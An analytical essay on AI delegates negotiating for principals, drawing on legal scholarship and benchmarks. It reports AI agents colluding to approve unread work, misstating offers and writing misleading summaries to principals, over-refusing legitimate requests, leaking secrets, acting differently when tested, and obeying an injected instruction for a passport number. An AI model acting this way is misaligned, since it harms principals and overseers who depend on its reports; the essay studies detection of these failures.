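Clients and their lawyers have the same problem. *Disputing Through Agents* (Gilson and Mnookin, 1994) describes a game in which two people, Able and Baker, ask a judge to divide $100 between them. Each has some information that helps their case and some that hurts it. Before the judge decides, each can disclose everything or hide the unfavourable part. If one side hides information, the other has to spend $15 to uncover some of it. The table shows what each ends up with, Able first.

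| | Baker discloses | Baker hides |
|---|---|---|
| **Able discloses** | $50, $50 | $15, $70 |
| **Able hides** | $70, $15 | $35, $35 |

If only Baker hides information, the judge sees all of Able's weak points and only some of Baker's, and awards Able $30. Able has already spent $15, which leaves $15. If both hide information, the judge still divides the money equally, but each has spent $15. Each gains $20 by hiding information, whatever the other does. So both hide it and end up with $35 each, although they could have had $50 each.

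A contract to disclose everything wouldn't solve this, because a judge often can't tell whether someone has broken it. An opposing lawyer who knows the case well may be sure that the other side is hiding something but unable to prove it. A lawsuit involves many exchanges of information, so each side could punish the other for hiding something. But both can roughly foresee the last exchange, after which neither can punish the other. If neither will cooperate then, neither has a reason to cooperate in the exchange before it, and so on back to the start.

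### Hiring a lawyer who won't hide information

Clients could escape the problem by hiring lawyers who refuse to hide information even when their clients want them to. Gilson and Mnookin suppose that some lawyers have a reputation for cooperating and that others, whom they call gladiators, don't. They then make three assumptions:

- Each client finds out whom the other has hired before the litigation starts.
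- A client who has hired a cooperative lawyer can switch at no cost if the other side has hired a gladiator.
- Nobody can change lawyers after the litigation starts.

Under these rules, a client risks nothing by starting with a cooperative lawyer. If the other side does the same, both get $50. If it doesn't, the client switches to a gladiator and gets $35, the same as if they had hired one at the start.

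The lawyer also needs a reason to stay cooperative. Cooperation is worth $15 to each client, so a client would pay up to that much extra for a lawyer with a reputation for cooperating. But once the other side has committed to disclosure, the client would gain $20 if the lawyer hid something, and could offer the lawyer up to $20 to do it. The lawyer will refuse only if a damaged reputation would cost more than the offer. Since one client pays at most $15 extra, the lawyer has to expect more such clients in future to have a reason to refuse $20.

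The economist Thomas Schelling discussed ways of committing oneself in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), including sending an agent whose instructions are hard to change. Bargainers often use such commitments to back up a tough demand, whereas these clients give up the chance to be tough. Schelling also pointed out to Gilson and Mnookin that a client may depend on their own lawyer to recognise a gladiator on the other side. A cooperative lawyer who reports a gladiator will lose the job, and so has a reason to keep quiet. Gilson and Mnookin reply that keeping quiet would leave the client with the $15 result and, if clients found out, ruin the lawyer's reputation.

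The three assumptions fit human lawyers fairly well. A lawyer's name appears on the first document in the case. Switching lawyers is cheap at that stage, but later the client has to pay the new lawyer to learn the facts.

They fit AI delegates less well. The supplier may know which model the clinic is using but not its instructions. Switching delegates late could also take almost no time, because a new one can read the whole record in seconds. The clinic could let an open delegate collect the supplier's figures and then hand them to a guarded one. To prevent this, the operator would have to refuse to pass on what its delegate had learned, or the two principals would have to agree on penalties for using it.

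An operator may be better than a single lawyer at resisting pressure from a client. Gilson and Mnookin show why size matters by comparing two accounting firms. One got more than 40% of its revenue from Equity Funding and failed to uncover a huge fraud there. The other, Peat Marwick, got only 0.5% of its revenue from its largest client. An operator with thousands of clinics as clients could likewise afford to lose one that wanted its delegate to break a promise.

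### Collusion that looks like conflict

Lawyers can also collude by prolonging a dispute. Gilson and Mnookin warn that two lawyers may do this to increase their fees, at the expense of both clients. In the litigation game, both lawyers could hide information and charge their clients for uncovering it. Each client would get $35 instead of $50, and the remaining $30 could go to the lawyers.

The clients may not notice, because each relies on their own lawyer to report misconduct by the other side. They might even be pleased to have such determined lawyers. A lawyer who joins a firm has more reputation to protect and colleagues with reason to keep watch. But many firms also reward conflict, because they pay lawyers according to how much they bill, and billing more hours may help young lawyers become partners.

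This meets the working definition of collusion against a principal if each lawyer keeps fighting to earn fees and because they expect the other to do the same. A check that looked only for friendly messages and quick concessions would miss it. Two AI delegates could do something similar if their operators charged for each message. But a long negotiation wouldn't prove collusion, since the most capable models in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* also took the most rounds.

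### An experiment with law students

*Does Disputing Through Agents Enhance Cooperation?* (Croson and Mnookin, 1997) tested whether people would choose cooperative agents under these rules. Harvard Law School students each picked an agent to play ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma for them. One agent always cooperated, one never did, and a third followed any mixture of moves the student specified in advance. A student earned $5 if both sides cooperated throughout and $3 if neither ever did. If one side always cooperated and the other never did, the cooperating side earned $1 and the other earned $7.

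In one group, the first choice was final. In the other, students who had picked the cooperative agent could switch if their opponent had picked a different one.

| | First choice final | Could switch |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 40 | 46 |
| Chose the cooperative agent | 17.5% | 76.1% |
| Cooperative moves | 39.0% | 80.4% |

All nine students who had the chance to switch did so, six to the agent that never cooperated and three to a mixture. The 80.4% must describe the students' first choices, since at most 26 students still had the fully cooperative agent after the switches. Counting the final agents instead gives about 64%.

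That is still a large effect. In the group that could switch, 13 of the 23 pairs ended up with a cooperative agent on both sides. If the other group's choices were paired at random, this would happen in about 3% of pairs.

The students' choices support the idea that people will authorise cooperation in advance if they can avoid being exploited. The experiment couldn't test whether lawyers keep their promises, because the agents were fixed lists of moves that no client could bribe. Croson and Mnookin acknowledge that they tested what follows from the model's assumptions, not whether they are realistic.

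### Changing both delegates' instructions

Able and Baker can both see that they will get $35 each if they don't cooperate. In many negotiations, the principals can't predict what their delegates will do. If each expects the other side to back down, neither will accept a compromise.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) defines a safe Pareto improvement as a change to both delegates' instructions that is certain to leave each principal at least as well off as the original instructions would. The simplest example is a prisoner's dilemma in which each side gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if neither does. Left to themselves, the delegates would not cooperate. If both principals allow their delegates only to cooperate, each principal gets 3 instead of 2.

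Their main example doesn't require the principals to know what the delegates would have done. Two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, want the same desert, which contains oil. Each sends a delegate, who can demand the desert or give it up, and can bring an army or leave it at home. Bringing an army is always the better choice, so both delegates will bring one. If both then demand the desert, there is a war.

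The countries can instead tell their delegates to leave the armies at home and to act as if a clash of demands were as bad as war. Each cell lists Aliceland's result first.

| Delegates' choices | Original result | Delegates' score under the new instructions | Countries' new result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only Aliceland's demands | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only Bobbesia's demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
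| Neither demands | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The delegates' scores are the same as before, so Oesterheld and Conitzer assume they will make the same choices. Choices that would have led to war now lead to a harmless dispute, and every other result stays the same. Neither country has to estimate how likely war was.

The delegates need the artificial score of −3. If they scored the dispute at its true value of 1, each would do better by demanding the desert whatever the other did, so both would always demand it. A country whose rival would otherwise have backed down would then get 1 instead of 2. A delegate can therefore serve its principal better by pursuing goals slightly different from the principal's. Such a delegate would score lower on Sourbut, Hammond and Wood's measure of individual alignment, although its country is no worse off.

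Each country must also make its instruction conditional on the other giving the same one, since a country that disarmed alone could be invaded and get −5. Once both have disarmed, Aliceland would prefer to send an army if it could, because that would get it 5, while the agreement gives it at most 2.

Sometimes one principal can make such a change alone. In another of Oesterheld and Conitzer's examples, two robots share a resource. The first robot's owner would always prefer it to steal from the resource, so the second robot wastes effort on guarding against theft. If the first owner commits their robot to honest use, with suitable goals for choosing between projects, the second robot can guard less and both owners benefit. The commitment has to hold because the first owner would then gain even more from a theft.

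The clinic and the supplier could use the same method to avoid a breakdown. Suppose each delegate may insist on a price that gives its own principal 38 and the other 12. If both insist, the talks fail and each principal gets 10. The principals could tell their delegates to sign the traded deal at 105 in that case, but to bargain as though the talks would still fail. If both insisted, each principal would then get 25, and the other results wouldn't change. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, call replacing a breakdown with a deal in this way "renegotiation".

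Payments between the principals make more of these improvements possible. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, give an example based on the game of chicken. If both players dare, each gets −9. If only one dares, that player gets 5 and the other gets 1, and if both swerve, each gets 3. The second player can also concede, which gives the first player 8 and the second 0. The second player would never choose to concede, but conceding produces the largest total.

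The players can therefore agree that whenever the first would have dared and the second would have swerved, the second will concede and the first will pay them 3. They then get 5 and 3 instead of 5 and 1. Similar arrangements for the other results turn each player's payoff of *v* into 0.5*v* + 2.5, which is never lower than before because no payoff in the original contest is above 5. Each player still ranks the results in the same order, so neither has a reason to play differently. In randomly generated games, Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that payments made safe Pareto improvements considerably more common and more valuable than earlier methods did.

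AI delegates might play two equivalent games differently. In Zeng and Rudzicz's experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted or refused the same secret channel depending on how the offer described it. A clinic's delegate that knew the talks couldn't really fail might also insist more often, despite its instructions.

A safe Pareto improvement doesn't show that the delegates are loyal, either. If they would have signed the fee deal under their original instructions, a change that gave each principal 7 instead of 6 would qualify, even though both principals would still be below their floors.

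### Which date to use

If a delegate had to do whatever its principal wanted at each moment, the supplier's delegate would have no reason to reveal its figures first. Both delegates would stay guarded, and each principal would get 15. The clinic therefore benefits from a delegate that will later refuse to exploit the supplier, even though the clinic will be tempted to overrule that delegate.

Judging both delegates by what their principals want midway has the same flaw as judging them by fully informed demands, because each principal would expect 38 and no deal can give both of them that.

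The best argument for asking later is that people often accept commitments they don't understand. Croson and Mnookin cite the legal scholar Russell Korobkin's point that litigants may not know the consequences of their choice of lawyer. A clinic that accepts an operator's standard terms may never have considered that the other side could break its promise.

How much this matters depends on the chance, *q*, that a delegate that promised to be open turns out to be guarded. For the clinic, committing to openness is better than having two guarded delegates if

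25(1 − *q*) + 12*q* > 15,

which is true when *q* is below about 77%. In the litigation game, the same calculation with 50, 15 and 35 gives a limit of about 43%. An informed client might therefore reject a commitment that an informed clinic would accept. An operator that describes only the benefits of openness hasn't given its principal enough information to choose.

The clinic may also change its mind because it learns something about the machine. If the builders' schedule makes early delivery worthless, the clinic's delegate shouldn't sign the traded deal just because the clinic approved of openness at the start. The clinic promised to exchange information honestly, which doesn't oblige it to buy anything. The delegate should respond to new facts about what a deal is worth to the clinic whenever they emerge, but it can refuse to use the supplier's disclosures against the supplier.

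Letting a delegate follow any cooperative policy that its informed principal would have chosen at the outset is too permissive, although the outset is the right time at which to judge the principal's choice. A commitment encourages the other side to cooperate only if the other side knows about it, and a policy that exists only as a guess about the principal's wishes can't have that effect. The rule would also let an operator invent a convenient policy after the deal.

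A better rule is that the principal must actually accept the policy in advance, after learning what it could lose.

The principal should also be able to end the talks or reject a deal it hasn't yet signed, just as a client can dismiss a lawyer at any time. The clinic would then have its alternative, worth 10, but couldn't use the supplier's figures to get 38.

The commitment can also be limited. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026), a post about AI agents that can make binding promises, suggests that agents might commit to some things early and put off other decisions until they know more. If one agent commits to getting at least 50% of a resource and the other to at least 70%, they can't reach a deal. The clinic could avoid this by promising to answer honestly for as long as the supplier does, without committing to a price.

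Project Swap, Anthropic's book exchange, included a small conflict of this kind. According to Colliander (2026), in *AI ska förhandla din lön*, Anthropic told half of the agents to be ruthless and the other half to help everyone get a book they liked. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Ifeng) reported in *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026) that some cooperative agents accepted books their participants had ranked lower so that nobody would go without. A participant might have agreed to that policy before knowing who would have to give way, then regretted it after seeing the book. But Anthropic chose the agents' instructions, so the participants hadn't set this policy themselves.

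Ruthless agents did better by only 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. Colliander also describes a study by Michelle Vaccaro of more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents, in which warm agents consistently did better than cold, ruthless ones. Cooperative instructions may therefore worsen a principal's results only slightly, or even improve them. But one agent in Vaccaro's study tried to trick its opponent into revealing private information, so a delegate still needs to be careful about whom it trusts.

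Anthropic has reportedly asked law firms how lawyers pursue their clients' interests while respecting a fair outcome. Colliander attributes this to a *Financial Times* report based on unnamed sources, and Anthropic declined to comment. One idea was for users to sign a document setting out the agent's task and rules. Anthropic was also considering how often an agent should check back with its user, and how to make it suspicious of other agents but not "paranoid".

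The clinic could consent to a cooperative policy by signing a document that explained the risks in terms it understood. If the delegate checked with the clinic often, the clinic could tell it about the builders' schedule, but would also have more chances to ask it to exploit the supplier. The supplier would have less reason to be open if it knew that the clinic could change the rules after every message.

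## What messages, terms and approval can show

If the clinic has signed a document that allows its delegate to be open, it should expect the delegate to share information, make concessions and get on well with the supplier's delegate. Colluding delegates would do all of this too, so the clinic needs evidence that would look different if they were colluding. It can read the messages, find out whether other delegates would have agreed to the same terms, and insist that the deal have the clinic's own approval.

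### Reading the messages

Delegates looking for joint gains reveal information that helps them find a trade. To reach the traded deal, the clinic's delegate said that delivery mattered more to the clinic than the warranty, and the delegates then changed the terms to suit both sides. A colluding delegate might instead reveal that the clinic would pay up to 120 for early delivery and get nothing for the clinic in return.

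A leaked limit is weak evidence of collusion, because careless delegates leak limits too. In SovereignNegotiation-Bench, Liu found that models told the other side their principal's limit in 2% to 80% of negotiations, depending on the model, although they had nothing to gain from it. Sixteen of the 17 models revealed the limit more often than they agreed to terms beyond it.

Candor between delegates is more suspicious when they are not also candid with their principals. To arrange the fee deal, the delegates would have to discuss the fees with each other without telling their principals. Delegates who had found that the supplier could deliver early at little cost would have no reason to hide it.

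The speed of a concession is a poor guide to collusion, because AI agents often accept the first offer they receive even when nobody has given them a reason to. Comparing what each principal gives up with what it gains is more useful. In the move from the plain deal to the traded deal, each principal gains more than it gives up. In the move from the traded deal to the padded deal, both delegates make a concession but both principals end up worse off, because the clinic pays 12 more for a warranty worth 5 and the supplier spends 15 to earn that 12.

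One exchange like that could be a mistake. If the same two delegates repeated it in contract after contract, the principals would have good reason to look for another explanation. Colluding delegates could also disguise a one-sided concession by starting at 130 and haggling down to 118.

Friendliness is even easier to fake, and it can help a principal, as the agents' warmth did in Vaccaro's study. It can also mislead a judge. Nakamura and colleagues had GPT-5.4 rate agents' messages for collusion on a scale from 0 to 5. When agents had a private channel, the ratings rose for models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which wrote long messages and were keen to coordinate, but not for the terse Gemini 2.5 Flash. Some of the difference may reflect writing style rather than the agents' plans.

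Delegates can have good reasons to talk in private, such as trying out an offer without committing to it or hiding their prices from competitors. Colluding delegates need to hide the conversation from their own principals, so it matters whether the principals can read it later.

Nakamura and colleagues tested how private communication affects groups of agents with a shared task. In the control group, all the agents used one public channel. In the other group, two agents also had a private channel. The researchers then measured how much closer those two came to their best available results than the other agents came to theirs.

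The pair's advantage grew in 11 of 19 models. This is weak evidence, because chance alone would increase the advantage in about half of the models. When the researchers told the pair to maximise their own joint reward, the advantage grew in 15 models. The judge's rating rose by at least one point in 15 models with that instruction but in only two without it. The private channel also gave the pair more room to communicate, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of this extra room from the effect of secrecy.

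### When toughness hurts the client

A principal that distrusts friendly delegates may prefer a combative one. *When Friends Become Foes* (Uribe, Sytch and Kim, 2019) examines what happens when lawyers who once worked on the same side face each other in court. It uses data on 4,913 American intellectual property lawsuits filed between 2000 and 2015, involving 21,757 outside lawyers and 11,206 corporate clients.

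Old ties between opposing lawyers seemed to make a trial less likely if their clients had never sued each other before. The estimated chance of a trial fell from 19% when none of the opposing lawyers had worked together to about 5% when most had. But when the clients had a history of suing each other, the same ties raised the chance of a trial to about 27%, and the case lasted about 30 months longer.

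These estimates describe extremes, and all the opposing lawyers had worked together in only 34 cases. When a fifth of the pairs of opposing lawyers had worked together, the chance of a trial was 14% for clients with no history of litigation and 18% for those with one.

The fighting seems to have been expensive. When a case between old adversaries ended, companies whose lawyers had ties to the other side lost an average of more than $120 million in market value.

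Uribe and colleagues think these lawyers were trying to prove their loyalty. A client in a bitter dispute may worry that its lawyer is too close to the other side, and the lawyer can respond by refusing routine courtesies, such as an extra day to file a document. Court records partly support this account. Lawyers with old ties made fewer procedural agreements when their clients were adversaries, but this explained only about 16% of the link between those ties and going to trial. Lawyers were also less cooperative when the client's in-house lawyers took part in the case.

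Uribe and colleagues considered whether the lawyers were colluding to earn more fees, as Gilson and Mnookin feared some might, and concluded that this was unlikely to be common. Colluding lawyers would do best to drag a case out and then settle it, since they would earn fees and still control the result. These cases were more likely to end in a trial, which has a very uncertain outcome. The researchers also point to professional norms and the difficulty of keeping so many lawyers in on a scheme. But trials bring in fees too, so their argument doesn't rule out collusion in particular cases.

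If they are right, the clients lost money because their lawyers were protecting their own reputations. This would not meet the working definition of collusion, because each lawyer could have behaved this way without any understanding with the other. The clients' suspicion may have caused some of the loss.

A clinic could make the same mistake by rating its delegate on how tough it sounds. If an operator trained delegates on such ratings, the delegates might learn to refuse harmless requests. Liu tested a simple program that never made a concession. The other side walked away from 97% of its negotiations, and the program got the right result in only 13% of them, mostly when no acceptable deal was possible.

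### What tests of AI delegates measure

*Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* introduces PrincipalBench, a set of 75 conversations in which an agent acts for one person while talking to someone else. In one, a car's owner is asking $15,000 but would accept $12,000, and doesn't want the buyer to know that. The agent can fail by stating the minimum, by giving in to a lower offer, or by hinting that the owner is in a hurry. It can also fail by putting a secret in an advertisement or revealing something about a third person.

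The sixth failure category is refusing something the principal wants, such as a summary of the principal's own notes. Without this category, an agent that refused everything would get a perfect score.

The study ran 13 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet, on 36 of the conversations. Nine models failed in less than 20% of trials. GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Qwen3.5-27B failed in 54% to 75%, and GLM-4.6 was in between.

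| Models | Leaked a secret | Refused a legitimate request |
|---|---|---|
| The nine with the fewest failures | 12% | 14% |
| The three with the most failures | 3% | 67% |

A test that counted only leaks would have rated the three worst models the most loyal. A clinic with such a cautious delegate would probably end up with the plain deal.

The study also tested instructions to treat the other side as an adversarial stranger. These helped some models but made the three models that refused most perform even worse. They also led agents to mistake their own principal for the stranger. In a separate set of 12 conversations designed to provoke this error, agents made it nine times. Labelling each message to show whom the agent was talking to reduced the errors to three.

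An agent needs to know which facts it can safely share. *Loyal Agents* divides a principal's information into what the task requires and what the other side could exploit. For the clinic, the order of its priorities would belong to the first group and its limit of 120 to the second. The paper's data set has 10,298 examples. Some involve bargaining, complaints or applications, and others involve purchases or financial advice in which someone tries to mislead the agent. The data set specifies in advance which facts are safe to share, but a real delegate has to work this out.

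During the training against an AI opponent, a judge scores the agent's progress on the task, *U*, and the share of secrets the opponent recovers from its reply, *L*, with more weight on the most damaging ones. Training rewards the agent with

*U* − 0.5*L*.

The penalty for leaks discourages oversharing, and the score for progress discourages silence. Three small models improved on both counts:

| Model | Leakage before | Leakage after | Progress before | Progress after |
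|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 58% | 19% | 52% | 60% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37% | 6% | 58% | 63% |
| Marin-8B | 57% | 13% | 51% | 62% |

Claude Opus 4.8, which didn't have this training, leaked 11% and scored 66% for progress. The researchers also tested two of the trained models against an opponent that wasn't used in training, and both kept more than 80% of the reduction in leakage. The models don't seem to have replaced leaks with lies. In samples of 500 replies from each model, at most 3.1% contained a false or misleading statement, and the rates were similar before and after training.

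Liu's benchmark checks more of an agent's duties. It has 1,764 scenarios, made by playing 252 situations with seven different tactics by the other side. The agent can ask a simulated principal for permission, and the program checks four duties besides loyalty:

- **Authority:** the agent asks before accepting an offer or sharing a document that needs approval.
- **Confidentiality:** it doesn't reveal sensitive facts, weaknesses or the limit.
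- **Candour:** it reports offers accurately to its principal.
- **Diligence:** it appeals to someone more senior when a company refuses to move.

An agent succeeds if it gets the right outcome without breaching loyalty, authority or confidentiality. The 17 models succeeded in 6% to 75% of scenarios, compared with 92% for a carefully written program. The models were all openly available and modest in size, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest delegates.

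The most effective tactic was to hide an instruction in the other side's message, for example by claiming that a compliance check required a passport number. This raised the share of negotiations with a breach by 16 percentage points. An agent that obeys such an instruction helps the other side because it has been tricked, but someone who saw only its actions could easily mistake this for collusion.

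Colosseum, a framework by Nakamura and colleagues, measures regret, which is how far a group falls short of its intended result. In one experiment, agents simulating hospital staff had to allocate patients and resources. The researchers told some of them to benefit themselves without lowering the group's total. If one of them controlled the shared resources, this subgroup usually gained an advantage over the other agents, while regret stayed at its normal level. Regret did not reflect this shift in who benefited, and it would not reflect the clinic's loss in the sell-out deal either.

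The fee deal would test these benchmarks in a different way, since it hurts both principals:

| Test | Whose result it measures | Could it detect the loss to both principals? |
|---|---|---|
| PrincipalBench | One principal's | No |
| *Loyal Agents* | One principal's | No |
| SovereignNegotiation-Bench | One principal's, against a scripted opponent | No, only the loss to the principal being represented |
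| Colosseum | The group's, and each agent's | Yes, if the objective is the principals' surplus after fees |

Even for one principal, a test that looked only at the price could miss the loss. With late delivery and a long warranty, the clinic would pay up to 95 and the supplier would accept no less than 95. The price in the fee deal is 95, so both delegates stayed within their limits, but the fees of 4 push both principals below their floors.

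AgenticPay measures what each side gains, so researchers could adapt it by adding payments to the operators and subtracting them from each principal's result. The adapted version would have two live delegates, a separate score for each principal and a known reason to collude.

### Changing one thing and bargaining again

Tests like these can show a loss, but not always its cause. AI delegates can easily bargain again, so an auditor can repeat a negotiation with one thing changed and see whether the terms change.

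Repeating a negotiation once isn't enough, because the same delegates can reach different terms by chance. Suppose the long warranty appears in 60 of 100 negotiations when the operators earn a commission on it, and in 20 of 100 when they don't. That difference is too large to be luck. But if the auditor had repeated the negotiation only once, the warranty would have been missing 40% of the time even with the commission still in place.

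The most direct change is to remove the side benefit. If the warranty disappears along with the commission, the commission was probably the reason for including it. That conclusion could be a false positive if the operators used the money to arrange repairs, since honest delegates would also drop a warranty that nobody would honour. The test could also give a false negative if an operator has trained its delegate to favour long warranties, because deleting the commission from the delegate's instructions wouldn't undo the training.

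Memory can cause a false negative as well. In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) studied pairs of AI agents that checked each other's code reviews. Their instructions allowed them to approve a review only after reading a complete log of the work. The logs were at least 2,000 characters long, and the agents could send only 200 characters in each of two rounds, so any approval broke the instructions. But the agents earned points for judging each other's work correctly, and most of the work was sound, so approving it usually earned them points.

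Cahyono counted it as collusion when both agents approved anyway. After a pair did this twice, Cahyono saved its history and continued from that point under different conditions, using 15 histories for each of three models.

| Condition | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards continue | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Agents learn that rewards have stopped | 56% | 100% | 97% |
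| Rewards stop and both memories are wiped | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Each figure is the share of later rounds in which both agents approved. The agents weren't bargaining for anyone, but delegates with long memories could behave similarly. An auditor who removed the commission but left the delegates' memories intact might wrongly conclude that the commission had never mattered.

Starting with fresh delegates avoids this but can create a false positive. The clinic's delegate may have learned from earlier purchases that the supplier's machines often break down. A fresh delegate wouldn't know this and may drop a warranty the clinic needed.

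A second option is to replace the clinic's delegate with one from another operator. The terms may then change just because the new delegate is more skilled, or stay the same despite collusion if the new operator has its own arrangement with the supplier.

When Cahyono left the rewards unchanged and replaced one colluding agent with a different model, collusion returned within five rounds in 69 of 90 runs. When the replacement was a fresh copy of the same model, it always refused to collude at first. An auditor should therefore pay most attention to the first deal after a replacement.

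The auditor can also replace the supplier's delegate while keeping the clinic's delegate and the supplier's costs and instructions the same. This tests whether the clinic's delegate behaves differently with one particular partner. But agents can do better or worse against different opponents without colluding with any of them. The PrincipalBench researchers trained a small model that failed in 33 of 108 trials against Claude Sonnet, 38 against GPT-5 and 49 against Gemini 3 Flash.

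A disloyal delegate might also treat every partner the same way. After the rewards stopped, Cahyono's colluding agents still approved a newcomer's work in 56% to 99% of cases, depending on the model, although the newcomer never approved theirs.

Used together, the three comparisons can separate explanations that any one of them would confuse. If they all worked perfectly, this is what would happen to the long warranty in the padded deal:

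| Reason for the warranty | Remove commissions | Replace the clinic's delegate | Replace the supplier's delegate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two operators share a commission | Disappears | Disappears | Disappears |
| The clinic's operator earns a commission from any seller | Disappears | Disappears | Stays |
| The clinic's delegate always asks for one | Stays | Disappears | Stays |
| The supplier's delegate always insists on one | Stays | Stays | Disappears |
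| The clinic has a good reason to want one | Stays | Stays | Stays |

Real results would be less clear, partly because several of these reasons could apply at once. Nakamura and colleagues also note that models may behave differently when they recognise a test, so a colluding delegate might behave well in every repetition.

### When approval counts as consent

The clinic could avoid some of this investigation by approving each deal before it becomes binding. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an agent must not take a material benefit from a third party in connection with the principal's business unless the principal consents. The consent counts only if the agent acts in good faith, deals fairly and discloses every material fact that it knows, or should know, would reasonably affect the principal's judgement. The agent can leave out facts that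 the principal already knows or has chosen not to hear.

The principal's consent must also cover either a particular transaction or a specified type of transaction that the principal could reasonably expect in the ordinary course of the relationship. An agent who acts for both sides must tell each side that it also represents the other. Two delegates from one operator might not count as a single agent, but their principals have the same reason to want to know that the delegates share an operator.

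For the fee deal, the clinic would need to know that the delegates' operators were taking 4 from each side. If its delegate knew that the supplier would deliver early for another 20, the clinic would need to know that too. A general statement in the operator's terms of service that it may earn fees would reveal neither fact.

Approval given afterwards must meet a similar standard. The Ninth Circuit's *4.7 Ratification*, a model jury instruction from a US federal appeals court, requires a deliberate decision made with "full and complete knowledge of all relevant events". Open Casebook's *Stockholder Ratification Doctrine* applies the same principle to companies and adds that the approval must be uncoerced. A clinic may feel it has little choice but to approve a deal if its delegate let the other dealer's offer lapse before asking.

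These rules may not protect people who use AI. Riedl and Desai observe that an AI agent seems to be allowed to benefit in secret because it isn't human. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) asks when an agent should have to inform its user and seek consent. Kolt also doubts that ordinary monitoring will work for agents that make decisions people can't interpret, at a speed and scale people can't match.

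The clinic's approval is weakest as evidence when the clinic has seen only a summary written by its own delegate. In the fee deal, the delegate could write that the clinic will get the machine with a long warranty for 95, and that this is as good as the other dealer's offer. Both statements are true before the fee is counted. If the delegate can make good and bad deals look equally attractive, the clinic will approve both, and its approval won't show which one it got.

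Delegates can also misstate the offer itself. In up to 27% of negotiations in Liu's tests, gpt-oss-20b asked its principal to approve an amount that the other side hadn't offered. No other model did this in more than 7% of negotiations. Some of these requests may have been proposals for a counter-offer.

Seeing the full record can help. In another of Cahyono's conditions, the agents were suddenly able to send complete logs, and Cahyono planted errors in one agent's work. The colluding agents had been approving summaries, but once they could read the logs, they approved faulty work in only two of 135 cases. The clinic could ask for the messages, the rejected offers and a list of any payments. Those records wouldn't reveal fees the two operators had arranged elsewhere.

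An independent offer gives the clinic something to compare with its delegate's account. A mediator who earns the same whatever the principals choose could propose the traded deal in place of the fee deal. This would work like a post-settlement settlement, except that the first deal would not yet be binding. Both principals would switch. Because they would have chosen between two stated deals, nobody would have to guess what a better-informed principal would prefer.

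The switch would prove that the fee deal was wasteful but not that the delegates had colluded. If the delegates argued against the new offer or failed to pass it on, that could be a further clue to collusion, although a loyal delegate might also be wary of a stranger's offer. The mediator should therefore send the offer directly to the principals.

In the lopsided deal, where only the price is in dispute, the clinic could instead ask a delegate from an unconnected operator to get a separate quote from the supplier for the same machine, with early delivery and a short warranty. If that quote were 106 instead of 118, the clinic would save 12, even if it never learned whether its first delegate had been disloyal or just less skilled.
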